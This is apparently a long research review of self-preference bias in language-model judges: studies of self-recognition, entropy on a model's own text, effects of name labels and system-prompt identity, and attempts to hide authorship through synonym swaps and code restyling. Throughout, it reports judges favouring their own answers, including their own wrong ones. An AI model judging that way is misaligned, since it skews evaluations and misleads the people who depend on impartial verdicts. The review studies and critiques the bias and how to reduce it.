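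In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) argued that judges favour predictable text, and favour their own only because they find it predictable. They used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared replies from two models. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other model's reply, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. For six open models, the researchers sorted the pairs by the difference in the replies' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a model finds a text. Four of the six favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did. In those four, the pattern was much the same whether or not one of the replies was the judge's own. On this account, Model A could favour Answer 1 without any sign that it had written it.

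Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. The six open models were early and mostly weak, such as Vicuna and Koala. One of them, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured predictable replies more than people did but underrated its own, so favouring predictable text does not always lead to self-preference.

Predictability is also a poor explanation for how models answer questions about authorship. Ackerman and Panickssery found correlations of at most 0.16 between a text's perplexity and their model's claim to have written it, often in the wrong direction. In most comparisons, the model would have recognised its own writing more accurately by claiming the more predictable text.

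### Entropy falls when a model reads its own text

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, May 2026) reports a clear trace of authorship in the predictions a model makes as it reads. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct replies to the same 20 prompts from itself and four other models, and measured the entropy of its predictions at each token. Entropy was lowest on Llama's own replies, whether they appeared as its own turn in a conversation, inside a user's message or as plain text. Llama's replies might have been easy for any model to predict, so the researchers had all five models read one another's replies. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own replies.

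The effect grew with the size of the model. It was about zero for models with around 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion. It also came from post-training, since the base version of Llama-3.1-70B had nearly the same entropy on its sibling's text as on everyone else's. For OLMo-3, a model with 32 billion parameters, G. and Lindsey could compare versions from successive stages of training:

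| Stage of OLMo-3's training | Entropy on its own text |
|---|---|
| Base model | no different from other models' text |
| After training on example answers | lower, but only in the assistant's turn |
| After direct preference optimisation | lower in all three formats |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | lower still in all three |

The second stage matters for judging because a judge prompt usually puts the texts being judged in a user's message. If OLMo-3's training had stopped after the example answers, it would have had higher entropy on its own text than on other models' text in a user's message.

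G. and Lindsey call the effect implicit recognition, although a model can show it without representing who wrote the text. They trace part of it to how surprising the model finds the preceding tokens. A run of unsurprising tokens makes the model more confident about the next one, and when the researchers pushed its activations in a direction that represents high surprise, the entropy of its predictions rose. A model may therefore predict its own text confidently just because the text is full of tokens it would have chosen.

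The growth with size resembles the rise in excess self-preference among the larger Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, but this does not show that the two are connected. G. and Lindsey did not ask their models to judge anything, and many other abilities also grow with size.

### Reporting authorship is a separate process

G. and Lindsey also tested whether a model can report that part of its answer is not its own. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food and explain why it found the food interesting. In some runs, they supplied the opening words, "Haggis is", for the model to continue. They then asked the model whether someone had planted the opening. On five of the eight topics, it reliably detected short planted openings.

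To find out how, the researchers replaced the model's stored activations for the question with those from a different question, one that had asked about haggis by name. The probability that the model reported the planted opening then fell below 0.01 on four of the five topics and to 0.16 on the fifth. The swap worked even after the model had finished the answer. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with what it was going to write, and to do so only when it has to report. When the researchers split the effect of the swap in two, the part along the directions for entropy and surprise changed nothing, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect.

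This could reconcile Wataoka and colleagues with Ackerman and Panickssery, as G. and Lindsey suggest. Predictability may affect how a model reads a text, and perhaps which text it prefers, while an explicit claim of authorship depends on something else. The experiment with planted openings is weak evidence about judging, though, because it used only one model, and because a judge that compares two finished answers in a fresh prompt has no record of what it had planned to write.

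In a follow-up, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had the same Llama model summarise 30 news articles in each of 22 roles, such as a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. In its default role as an ordinary assistant, the model then estimated the probability that it had written each summary. It gave 0.89 for the librarian's summaries, 0.85 to 0.88 for its ordinary ones and 0.05 for the pirate's, although the same weights had produced them all. Explicit recognition therefore seems to depend on the model's usual voice, and a change of voice can stop the model from recognising its own text. Recognition was also not always mutual between roles. As a pirate, the model gave the dragon's summaries a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it gave the pirate's only 0.30.

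G. also tried famous passages, such as Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence. The model had memorised these, so its entropy on them was very low, but it hardly ever claimed to have written them. Low entropy is therefore not enough to make the model claim a text. Among the 22 roles, however, the default assistant claimed a summary less often the more its entropy on that summary exceeded that of the role that had written it (a correlation of −0.81). A role with a strong style would probably both raise the assistant's entropy and make it less likely to claim the summary, though, so the correlation does not show whether the model relies on entropy or style.

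### Claiming the better answer

Some of the models Davidson and colleagues tested did worse than chance at identifying their own answers. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that recognised nothing should score 50%, so GPT-3.5 was using a misleading cue, which Davidson and colleagues concluded was quality. The models tended to agree on whose answers to choose, in roughly the order of public leaderboards, and the pattern stayed the same when the researchers asked which answer they preferred. This may be because post-training rewards a model for producing the best answer, so it takes the best answer on offer to be its own.

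In August 2026, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, examined this quality heuristic on a larger scale, with up to 21 models from seven developers. The models wrote answers to 250 prompts of four kinds, namely summaries of how-to articles, open-ended chat requests, sensitive questions and programming tasks. The researchers then varied how they asked about authorship:

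- In pairs, the model saw its own answer beside another model's and chose the one it had written. With single texts, it saw one answer and accepted or denied authorship, knowing that half the answers were its own.
- In the user format, the answers appeared inside a user's message, as in an ordinary judge prompt. In the assistant format, they appeared in the conversation as if the model had just written them.

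In the user format, they also ran a version with nearly identical wording that asked about quality instead of authorship. For single texts, they gave the model's own text and the other text equal weight, because a model that denies writing every text would be right about all the texts by others. With equal weights, such a model scores 50%.

Accuracy was generally higher and much more variable in pairs than with single texts, and in the user format than in the assistant format. In pairs in the user format, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 80% or more on all four kinds of task, and Qwen 3 80B reached about 95% on summaries, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite fell well below 50% on several. With single texts, most models were close to chance. The effect of task type differed between models. GPT-OSS-120B, which refuses most of the sensitive questions, recognised itself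 much better on these with single texts than in pairs.

The results depended heavily on quality. For each kind of task, St. Amand and colleagues compared how often a model chose its own text when asked about authorship and when asked about quality. The R² between the two rates (the share of the variation in one that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for) was 0.61 to 0.89 for pairs of texts, depending on the task, and 0.04 to 0.75 for single texts. Models also recognised themselves more easily against weaker authors. For pairs in the user format, every 100 points of advantage on the Arena leaderboard, which rates models by people's votes, went with a gain of about 15 percentage points in self-recognition.

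A model that took both questions to mean "Which text is better?" would produce an R² of 1, so 0.89 is close to what we would expect if it recognised nothing. St. Amand and colleagues therefore estimated how each model would do against an author with the same leaderboard rating. The table gives some of their estimates for the user format, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Pairs | Single texts |
|---|---|---|
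| Qwen 3 80B | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.44 | 0.46 |

In paired comparisons, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above 0.5, 17 of them clearly. St. Amand and colleagues take this as evidence that quality is only part of the explanation and that some models recognise their own text.

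This evidence is weaker than it looks. The leaderboard measures what people prefer, and a judge that overrates its own writing will prefer its own text even when people rate the other author equally. If it claims to have written whichever text it prefers, it will appear to recognise itself. Some of the estimates are also extrapolations. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rating, 82 points below the next model, so its 0.64 is an estimate for a comparison with an equally rated author that never took place. When the researchers kept only pairs of authors within 20 points of each other, some models stayed above chance, but few comparisons remained and many of them were between models from the same developer.

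Claude 3 Opus's half-refusals may be better evidence of real recognition. Opening with a refusal seldom improves an answer, yet Opus identified these answers as its own more often than its plain ones.

A judge might also rely on whether an answer agrees with its own reading of the material. If Model A interprets the lighthouse story the same way when judging as it did when writing Answer 1, it could treat the match as evidence that it wrote the answer, or only as evidence that the answer is right. St. Amand and colleagues did not control for correctness or length, so both may contribute to their results.

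### Why studies disagree on whether models recognise themselves

The three best-known studies of self-recognition seem to contradict one another, but they put different questions to different models.

| Study | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues (2024) | pick its own news summary from a pair | GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time |
| Davidson and colleagues (2024) | pick its own answer from two to five | strong models above chance, weak ones below |
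| Bai and colleagues (2025) | accept or deny a single text, or name its author | no better than chance |

Panickssery and colleagues tested only GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, comparing each model's summaries with those of the other two and with human ones. Their human annotators ranked GPT-4's summaries above those of the other two models, so GPT-4 would often have been right if it simply claimed the better summary as its own. The same tendency explains why Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from GPT-4's. Davidson and colleagues tested ten models of very different strength, and their results showed both the advantage this tendency gives strong models and the matching disadvantage it gives weak ones. The two sets of data are compatible, even though Panickssery and colleagues concluded that models recognise themselves and Davidson and colleagues found no general sign of it.

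*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) set a much harder task. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, each wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones. Each model then read every text on its own and chose the author from a list of the ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, and random guessing would give 10%. At least 94% of their guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts, and at least half of the models never named themselves. In their reasoning, the models often associated good writing with these two families. This looks like the quality heuristic again, except that the models credited good writing to well-known models instead of to themselves.

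In a yes-or-no version of the task, the models were right on average 82% of the time on short texts and 72% on long ones, which is worse than the 90% from always answering "no". But accuracy also depends on how readily a model claims a text, not only on whether it can recognise its own. GPT-5 almost never claimed a text, reasoning in one case that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". Panickssery and colleagues had found the same reluctance in GPT-4, but still counted it as able to tell authors apart when shown one text at a time, because they compared its confidence across texts and ignored whether it answered "yes".

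Whether a model can recognise itself therefore depends on how one asks, as St. Amand and colleagues conclude. Unfortunately, the usual judging format, a pair of answers in a user's message, is among those in which models score best. Even there, the scores measure what a model can do when someone asks about authorship, while a judge normally has to answer a different question.

### Training models to recognise themselves

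If recognition causes self-preference, making a model better at recognising its own text should make it favour that text more. Panickssery and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Using summaries of 500 news articles, they trained each model to pick its own summary over one by a different model or a person. They then measured recognition and preference on 500 other articles. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. The table shows how GPT-3.5 scored on CNN/DailyMail articles after training on articles from the same source. A score of 0.5 means no tendency either way.

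| GPT-3.5 after training to pick | Recognition of own summary | Preference for own summary |
|---|---|---|
| (no extra training) | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| its own summary | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| the more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| the summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Recognition and preference moved together, and training on one news source carried over to another. The researchers checked that the training had not simply made the models write better summaries. The control models fell on the same line as the others, and the researchers took this as support for their hypothesis because it suggests that the link does not depend on one kind of training.

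The controls can also count against the hypothesis. Training GPT-3.5 to pick the longer summary taught it nothing about authorship, yet it began to reject its own summaries both when asked which one it wrote and when asked which one it preferred. It probably kept picking the longer summary whatever the question, and its own were usually shorter. Similarly, a model trained to identify a certain style as its own may keep choosing that style when asked which summary it prefers. Its recognition and preference scores would then rise together without one causing the other.

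Llama 2 fits the line less well. Its recognition score on the XSum dataset fell from 0.51 to 0.45 after training on 500 XSum articles, while copies that had learned to answer at random scored up to 0.67. Before any training, Llama 2 reversed 89% of its preferences when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, so its scores may contain little information about authorship. Panickssery and colleagues write that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes favouritism.

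St. Amand and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 3 30B, and a wider range of tests. They trained each model on a small set of examples in one format or on one kind of task, then tested it on the others. Recognition usually improved on those too. They had never trained the models to express a preference, but the rate at which the models preferred their own text rose by a median of 0.25 with pairs of texts and by 0.07 with single texts.

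St. Amand and colleagues then used the trained models as judges on the 805 requests of AlpacaEval, where each judge ranked its own answers among those of the other models. The models changed most after learning to recognise their own text in pairs, on chat requests in the user format. GPT-OSS-20B then ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher, and Qwen 3 30B 0.45 places higher. The gains were 0.14 and 0.37 after training on single texts, and smaller and less consistent after most other kinds of training. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower than before in five of seven cases, although it had come to prefer them in pairwise comparisons. The researchers suspect that this was noise, or that the model was too small to apply what it had learned to a ranking. They did not check whether the new rankings were more or less accurate.

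In a further experiment, St. Amand and colleagues trained models to claim text that another model had written. GPT-OSS-20B learned to claim Qwen 3 30B's answers as its own, and as a judge it then moved them up by 1.14 places. Qwen learned to claim GPT-OSS-120B's answers and moved them up by 0.33 places. The researchers argue that the training had not just made the models more sensitive to style in general, since that would give them no reason to favour the particular text they had learned to claim.

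### Recognition or a common cause

The experiment with borrowed authorship shows that models favour whatever text they have learned to call their own. It doesn't show whether a judge favours the text because it takes itself to be the author or because it has learned to pick that style. The effect was strongest when training looked most like judging, as one would expect if a habit of picking carried over between similar prompts. But training on single texts, which did not involve choosing between two answers, also moved the models' own answers up the ranking, and a simple habit of picking makes that hard to explain. One could separate the two explanations by training a model to attribute a style to a third party, such as "author K", and testing whether it comes to prefer that style too.

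In models that haven't been trained to recognise authorship, perceived quality could explain the whole correlation between recognition and self-preference. If a model claims whatever text it likes as its own, its claims will match its preferences even if it recognises nothing. This could also explain the correlation of 0.63 that Mahbub and Feng report between recognition and self-preference. Quality is a less convincing explanation after training, because the training examples rewarded the models for identifying an author. The best evidence that recognition causes self-preference therefore comes from models trained to be good at recognition, and it does not show how much of an ordinary judge's bias comes from its weaker recognition.

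Agreement with the judge's own conclusion cannot explain all of the bias either. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers more often than for answers from proxies that had made the same mistake. Something in the wording or reasoning must have caused the difference.

Predictability remains a serious candidate for the cause of the favouritism, but nobody has yet tied the entropy effect to verdicts, and the link between perplexity and verdicts rests on models from 2023 and a few later Llama models. If predictability does drive the favouritism, checking whether a judge still identifies an edited answer as its own would be a misleading test of the disguise. The judge might no longer do so but still prefer the answer because it is easier for the judge to predict than the competitor's.

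## Hiding names and changing a few words

The easiest authorship cue to remove is the author's name, which researchers can hide by labelling the candidates "Answer 1" and "Answer 2". Names can greatly change a judge's verdicts, but judges often favour their own answers even when they see no names. Mahbub and Feng therefore edited the text itself, replacing two words.

### The effect of a name label

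In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. The prompt usually marks which earlier answer is the model's own and which is a peer's. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed these markers, a step they call response anonymisation, so that a model could not use the labels to tell its own answer from a peer's. The identity bias they found was mostly deference, with models uncritically adopting a peer's answer far more often than they stuck to their own.

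Model names also have reputations. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post for each of ten titles. The models then picked the best of the three posts for each title, with the model names hidden, shown correctly or swapped. The table shows how often Claude picked its own posts. Random picking would give 33%.

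| Name on Claude's posts | Claude picked its own post |
|---|---|
| none | 46.7% |
| Claude | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 54.2% |
| Gemini | 18.5% |

Gemini picked its own posts 45.3% of the time when names were hidden, 11.3% when the posts carried its own name and 51.4% when they carried Claude's. Hiding the names therefore increased Gemini's preference for its own posts. Saraf and colleagues write that judges favoured whatever they believed to be their own, but an effect of reputation fits these figures better, since Gemini avoided posts labelled with its own name. Claude still mostly picked the posts it had written when they carried ChatGPT's name and Gemini's posts carried Claude's. The test used only ten titles, so the exact percentages mean little.

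### Telling a model who it is

A model's name can trigger self-preference only if the judge connects the name with itself. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji tested this connection in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) with a word-association task. They gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. A score of 1 means the model always put its own name with the pleasant words and its rival's with the unpleasant ones, and 0.5 means no preference.

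GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on their public websites, but GPT-4o's preference disappeared when the researchers used its programming interface. They suspected that the difference came from the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The website's system prompt apparently includes a line naming the model, which is absent when the programming interface is used. The researchers then added the line themselves, sometimes with a false name.

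| Identity in GPT-4o's system prompt | Preference for GPT over Gemini | Preference for GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| the rival model | 0.002 | 0.004 |

GPT-4o preferred whichever name the prompt had assigned to it. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, except that under GPT's name it had almost no preference between GPT and Gemini (0.56). Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models also showed self-preference under their true names, and false names weakened or reversed it. The effect also appeared with Kingo, a model the researchers invented, so a name doesn't need an existing reputation to be preferred.

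To test whether the models were simply playing a part, Lehr and colleagues added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, which hardly changed the results. This is weak evidence against role-play, because a model could try to be neutral while still playing Gemini. A more informative check used the prompt "You are not ChatGPT", which mentions the same name but often strengthened the preference for the other model, so mentioning a name does not by itself explain the effect.

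The assigned name also affected more practical judgments. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated job candidates who had praised one model and dismissed another. They also rated security software and medical chatbots built on one of the models. In 20 of 24 tests, they gave significantly higher ratings to the option associated with their assigned name, though most differences were below a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Under its true name, Gemini favoured the option associated with Gemini in only two of six tests, and in another it rated a Claude-powered medical chatbot as safer.

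Lehr and colleagues did not ask any model to judge its own writing, so their study shows the effect a name can have but not how much ordinary self-preference depends on names. The study also suggests checking both the judge's system prompt and the labels on the candidates. Leaving out the judge's name may not be enough if the candidates have labels such as "your response", because both models still paired words such as "me" and "myself" with pleasant words when they had no system prompt.

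### Labels without model names

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tested such labels on ten recent judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To remove writing style altogether, the researchers had each model make 30 selections instead of writing. For each selection, the model picked the 20 most useful items for a story from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The judges then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

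For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs, each matching one of the judge's own selections with one by another model that it had rated almost equally without labels. Some selections appeared in more than one pair. The judge then rated every selection three times labelled as "your own selection" and three times labelled as the work of "another language model". The "your own selection" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points compared with the other label, whichever model had made the selection. Compared with their ratings without labels, six judges gave higher ratings to selections labelled as their own and lower ratings to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

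True authorship made no significant difference, but the researchers had matched the pairs on the judge's own ratings, which made a difference less likely. The ratings without labels are better evidence. They showed an average self-preference of 0.18 points after the researchers adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were. This fell to zero when they left out two judges that gave nearly every selection the same scores. But the judges differed widely, so some may still have favoured their own selections while others marked them down.

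*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* then repeated the label test on research proposals, after Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12. Labels can therefore bias a judge's ratings of full-length text too, though not always in favour of the supposed author.

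### Favouritism without labels

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* compared the same judgments with names shown and hidden. Eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered physicians' clinical questions and then ranked all eight answers to each question. The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is how many places higher a judge ranks its own answer than the other seven judges rank it on average. If Model A ranks its own answer second and the others rank it fourth on average, the bias is 2.

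On 200 questions, the average bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Hiding the names did not reduce the bias, even though the prompt in that condition also told the judges not to guess which model had written which answer. All eight judges favoured their own answers in both conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.98 places with names hidden and 2.90 with names shown.

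This seems to conflict with the strong effect of the label "your own selection", but the medical judges may not have recognised their own names. Their prompt cast them as expert physicians. If it never stated which model was judging, GPT-5.6 Sol may have been no more able to recognise "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own name than GPT-4o was to recognise "GPT" without a system prompt. A reputation effect may also have worked against some judges. The experiment shows that favouritism can survive without names, but it is a weaker test of how a judge behaves when it can identify its own answer.

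The other judges are also an imperfect standard. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* had no completed physician review to compare them with, so a judge could have ranked its own answer higher because the answer had a merit that the others missed. It could also have favoured a way of answering that it uses itself, and hiding names would not remove that preference. For example, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, although length did not explain the bias consistently across the paper's two tasks.

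### Replacing two words

In a method published in March 2026, Mahbub and Feng tried to disguise the text itself. They used the 2,086 validation questions of QuALITY, whose passages average about 4,200 words. Their five main judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Each model chose one of four options for every question and gave a short reason. They then paired each model's answers with those of the other models and kept the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

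They first checked whether recognition and preference were correlated. For pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong, which they call harmful cases, they asked the judge in separate prompts which answer was correct and which it had written. Across 6,669 examples, the two choices correlated at 0.63. This comes closer to testing the example reading of the self-recognition hypothesis than comparing whole models does. But the judge could also have answered both questions by picking the option it agreed with.

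The researchers then asked Llama-3.3-70B, which was not one of the judges, to choose two words in the judge's answer and suggest synonyms. It had to avoid words from the question and common function words such as "the". In the lighthouse example, Model A's reason might change from "Her restlessness in the opening scene underscores this" to "Her unease in the opening scene highlights this". Option 2 and Model B's answer would stay the same.

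The idea came from methods for detecting machine-written text. These methods rely on the fact that small edits tend to make a text much less predictable to the model that wrote it, but change the predictability of other texts less. Mahbub and Feng reasoned that self-recognition might be equally sensitive to small edits.

All five judges became more accurate on the harmful cases, and the researchers report that recognition fell, especially among the stronger models. They repeated the test with four more judges. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of harmful cases in which the judge chose the other model's correct answer, and recognition is the percentage of pairs in which it correctly identified its own answer.

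| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recognition before | Recognition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.78 | 33.52 | 8.28 | 7.11 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.84 | 32.18 | 66.99 | 65.89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.28 | 31.43 | 76.23 | 72.94 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.56 | 63.94 | 46.17 | 42.84 |

The improvement is small compared with the number of errors that remain. Kimi-K2 picked its own wrong answer in about 71% of harmful cases before the edit and 68% after it. Mistral-Small improved most but still picked its own wrong answer two times in three.

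### Whether lost recognition explains the gain

For GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.5-Air, recognition fell by about as many points as accuracy rose. This would make sense if these judges stopped preferring exactly the answers they stopped recognising. But Kimi-K2's accuracy rose by 3.3 points while its recognition fell by only 1.1, and Mistral-Small's gain in accuracy was nearly six times its fall in recognition.

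The mismatch does not refute the hypothesis. The recognition figures cover all pairs, but the accuracy figures cover only the harmful ones, and recognition might have fallen further on those. A small net fall in recognition could also result from larger changes in both directions, and a judge may give the same reply while becoming less confident that it wrote the answer.

This explanation fits Mistral-Small less well. It identified its own answer only 8% of the time, yet before the edit it preferred its own wrong answer in 73% of harmful cases. Unless the low recognition score mostly reflects inconsistent replies, Mistral-Small usually attributed the other answer to itself and still preferred its own. The reported recognition therefore cannot account for much of its self-preference, and a further drop of one percentage point in recognition is unlikely to explain the largest gain in the table.

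A change in predictability could explain the gain even if recognition plays no part. If replacing "underscores" with "highlights" makes the answer harder for Model A to predict, Model A might rate it lower, whether or not it would still identify the answer as its own. This is especially plausible because the method started from text detection. To test it, one could choose pairs of synonyms that are equally unusual for most models, but where one makes the text much less predictable to the judge. One could then compare how the two synonyms affect the judge's verdicts.

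Part of the gain might also come from discarding inconsistent verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 70 wrong and 30 correct verdicts before the edit, and the edit makes ten of the wrong ones depend on the order of the answers. Discarding those ten raises accuracy from 30% to 33%, although the judge still gives only 30 correct verdicts. A system that treats inconsistent verdicts as ties would still benefit, but less than the accuracy figures suggest.

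### Checks for damaged answers

An edit that made the judge's answer worse would also reduce self-preference. Mahbub and Feng therefore showed the same pairs, before and after editing, to judges that had written neither answer. These third-party judges changed their preferences much less than the judges whose own answers had been edited. The researchers also used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a stand-in for human readers and found that the edit had little effect on quality.

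They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers with their edited versions. Five people judged each pair without knowing which was the original, giving 2,500 judgments. A binomial test, which checks whether choices differ from an even split, found no difference in quality. With that many judgments, it should have detected an average preference of two or three percentage points for either version, so the edits probably did no obvious damage.

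These checks make it unlikely that poor quality explains the whole effect. They do not show that recognition is the cause, since predictability would produce the same pattern. A synonym could make the text less predictable mainly to the model that wrote it, so third-party judges and human readers would notice little difference.

Mahbub and Feng evaluated disguises by whether they changed a judge's preferences much more when the edited answer was the judge's own than when it was another model's. They compared two-word replacement with four-word replacement, spelling errors and Tarot, a system trained to rewrite text to hide its author. This standard helps rule out edits that put off every reader, as spelling errors might. But the ratio between the two changes is not enough to choose a disguise, because an edit that barely changes preferences in either case could still have a high ratio. The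 ratio also doesn't measure whether the judge's verdicts are correct.

### Overall accuracy

The same edit can make a judge reject its own answer when that answer is right. Mahbub and Feng therefore measured accuracy over all pairs with exactly one correct answer.

| Judge | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.35 |
| Kimi-K2 | +2.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.49 |
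| Llama-4-Scout | +0.49 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +0.05 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.26 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | −1.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.80 |

Six of nine judges improved, which the researchers take as evidence that the edit preserves legitimate self-preference. DeepSeek-V3 does not fit that description, because its overall accuracy fell by 2.80 points. Its own answer was the correct one in about 66% of its pairs, so the edit could easily make more correct verdicts wrong than wrong verdicts correct. If its accuracy on harmful cases rose by three points, its accuracy on the other pairs must have fallen by nearly six. Among the main judges, DeepSeek-V3 also had the clearest harmful self-preference, so it most needed a remedy.

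The large gain for Llama-3.1-8B is equally hard to attribute to reduced favouritism, because *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* found no excess self-preference in this judge on QuALITY. A simpler explanation is that weak models write many wrong answers, so anything that makes those answers slightly less attractive will raise the judge's accuracy, whatever made the judge choose them.

Mahbub and Feng did not measure their gains against a proxy baseline. They would have had to replace two words in another model's equally wrong answer and check whether the judge's votes for it fell as much. If the votes did, the edit would remedy bad judging rather than self-preference. The third-party test comes close to this, but it compares different judges reading the same answer, not the same judge reading its own wrong answer and another model's.

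Synonym replacement also changed only the judge's own answer. Mahbub and Feng did not test it on both answers, which would be fairer in a benchmark because any slight damage would affect both. Editing both might cancel the gain if it came from making one answer less attractive, but the gain should survive if it came from hiding authorship. The researchers also did not control separately for how long or persuasive the answers were.

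### Restyling code

To test whether disguising authorship works outside reading comprehension, Mahbub and Feng used short programs from MBPP+. The judges were Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, and the opponents were six other models. They took pairs in which the judge's program was wrong and the opponent's was correct, and had another model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, rewrite the judge's program in a different style, for example by replacing a loop that builds a list step by step with a single expression. Qwen had to leave the comments unchanged, and the researchers discarded the 2% of programs whose output changed on the test cases.

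The table gives accuracy and recognition on these pairs before and after restyling, in per cent.

| Opponent | Llama-3.1-70B accuracy | Llama-3.1-70B recognition | Llama-3.3-70B accuracy | Llama-3.3-70B recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.2 → 18.2 | 68.2 → 68.2 | 14.3 → 35.7 | 35.7 → 30.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.7 → 35.3 | 42.9 → 32.4 | 22.7 → 54.5 | 13.6 → 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 → 37.2 | 25.6 → 17.1 | 39.0 → 50.0 | 6.9 → 3.6 |
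| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.3 → 42.9 | 46.7 → 42.9 | 66.7 → 83.3 | 0 → 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.2 → 22.2 | 33.3 → 55.6 | 37.5 → 50.0 | 12.5 → 12.5 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 14.3 → 22.2 | 39.3 → 25.9 | 13.3 → 13.3 | 33.3 → 20.0 |

Accuracy rose in eight of the twelve comparisons and fell in none, but the samples are tiny. The percentages are consistent with groups of about six to 43 pairs, so the rise from 66.7% to 83.3% could be one more correct verdict out of six. If the groups are the smallest that fit the percentages, Llama-3.1-70B gained only about six correct verdicts in 150.

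Gains in accuracy do not closely match changes in recognition. Llama-3.3-70B improved most against GPT-3.5 Turbo, although its recognition did not fall. Against Llama 3.2 1B, it never identified its own program, before or after restyling, but still became more accurate. Against GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B recognised its own programs less often after restyling but became no more accurate. With so few pairs, some of this is probably chance, but the results give little support to the idea that restyling works by preventing recognition. Restyling might also make a bug easier to see, even if the program's output stays the same.

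### Removing comments and names from both programs

Restyling left the comments in place, and these may be an important cue. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, September 2026) tested whether five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, could recognise their own Python programs. When the models chose between two programs, their accuracy depended mostly on which was longer. Across 14 combinations of judge and opponent, accuracy had a 0.93 correlation with how often the judge's own program was longer. GPT-5 identified its own program 81.9% of the time against Grok 4 Fast, but always choosing the longer program would have been right 97.5% of the time.

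Barkhordar and Thapa then applied the same rules to every program, removing comments, documentation and type annotations (notes on what kind of data a function takes or returns), replacing local variable names with neutral ones and standardising the layout. The programs passed their tests as often as before. Of twelve recognition results they remeasured, ten were no longer distinguishable from chance. The other two tracked a difference in length that the rules had not removed.

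They also measured self-preference without labels. For each pair of authors, they asked both models to judge the same programs and compared how often each chose the first author's work. If both models favoured the first author's programs only because they were better, the difference would be zero. Only Claude Haiku clearly favoured its own programs, and this preference disappeared once the researchers normalised both candidates.

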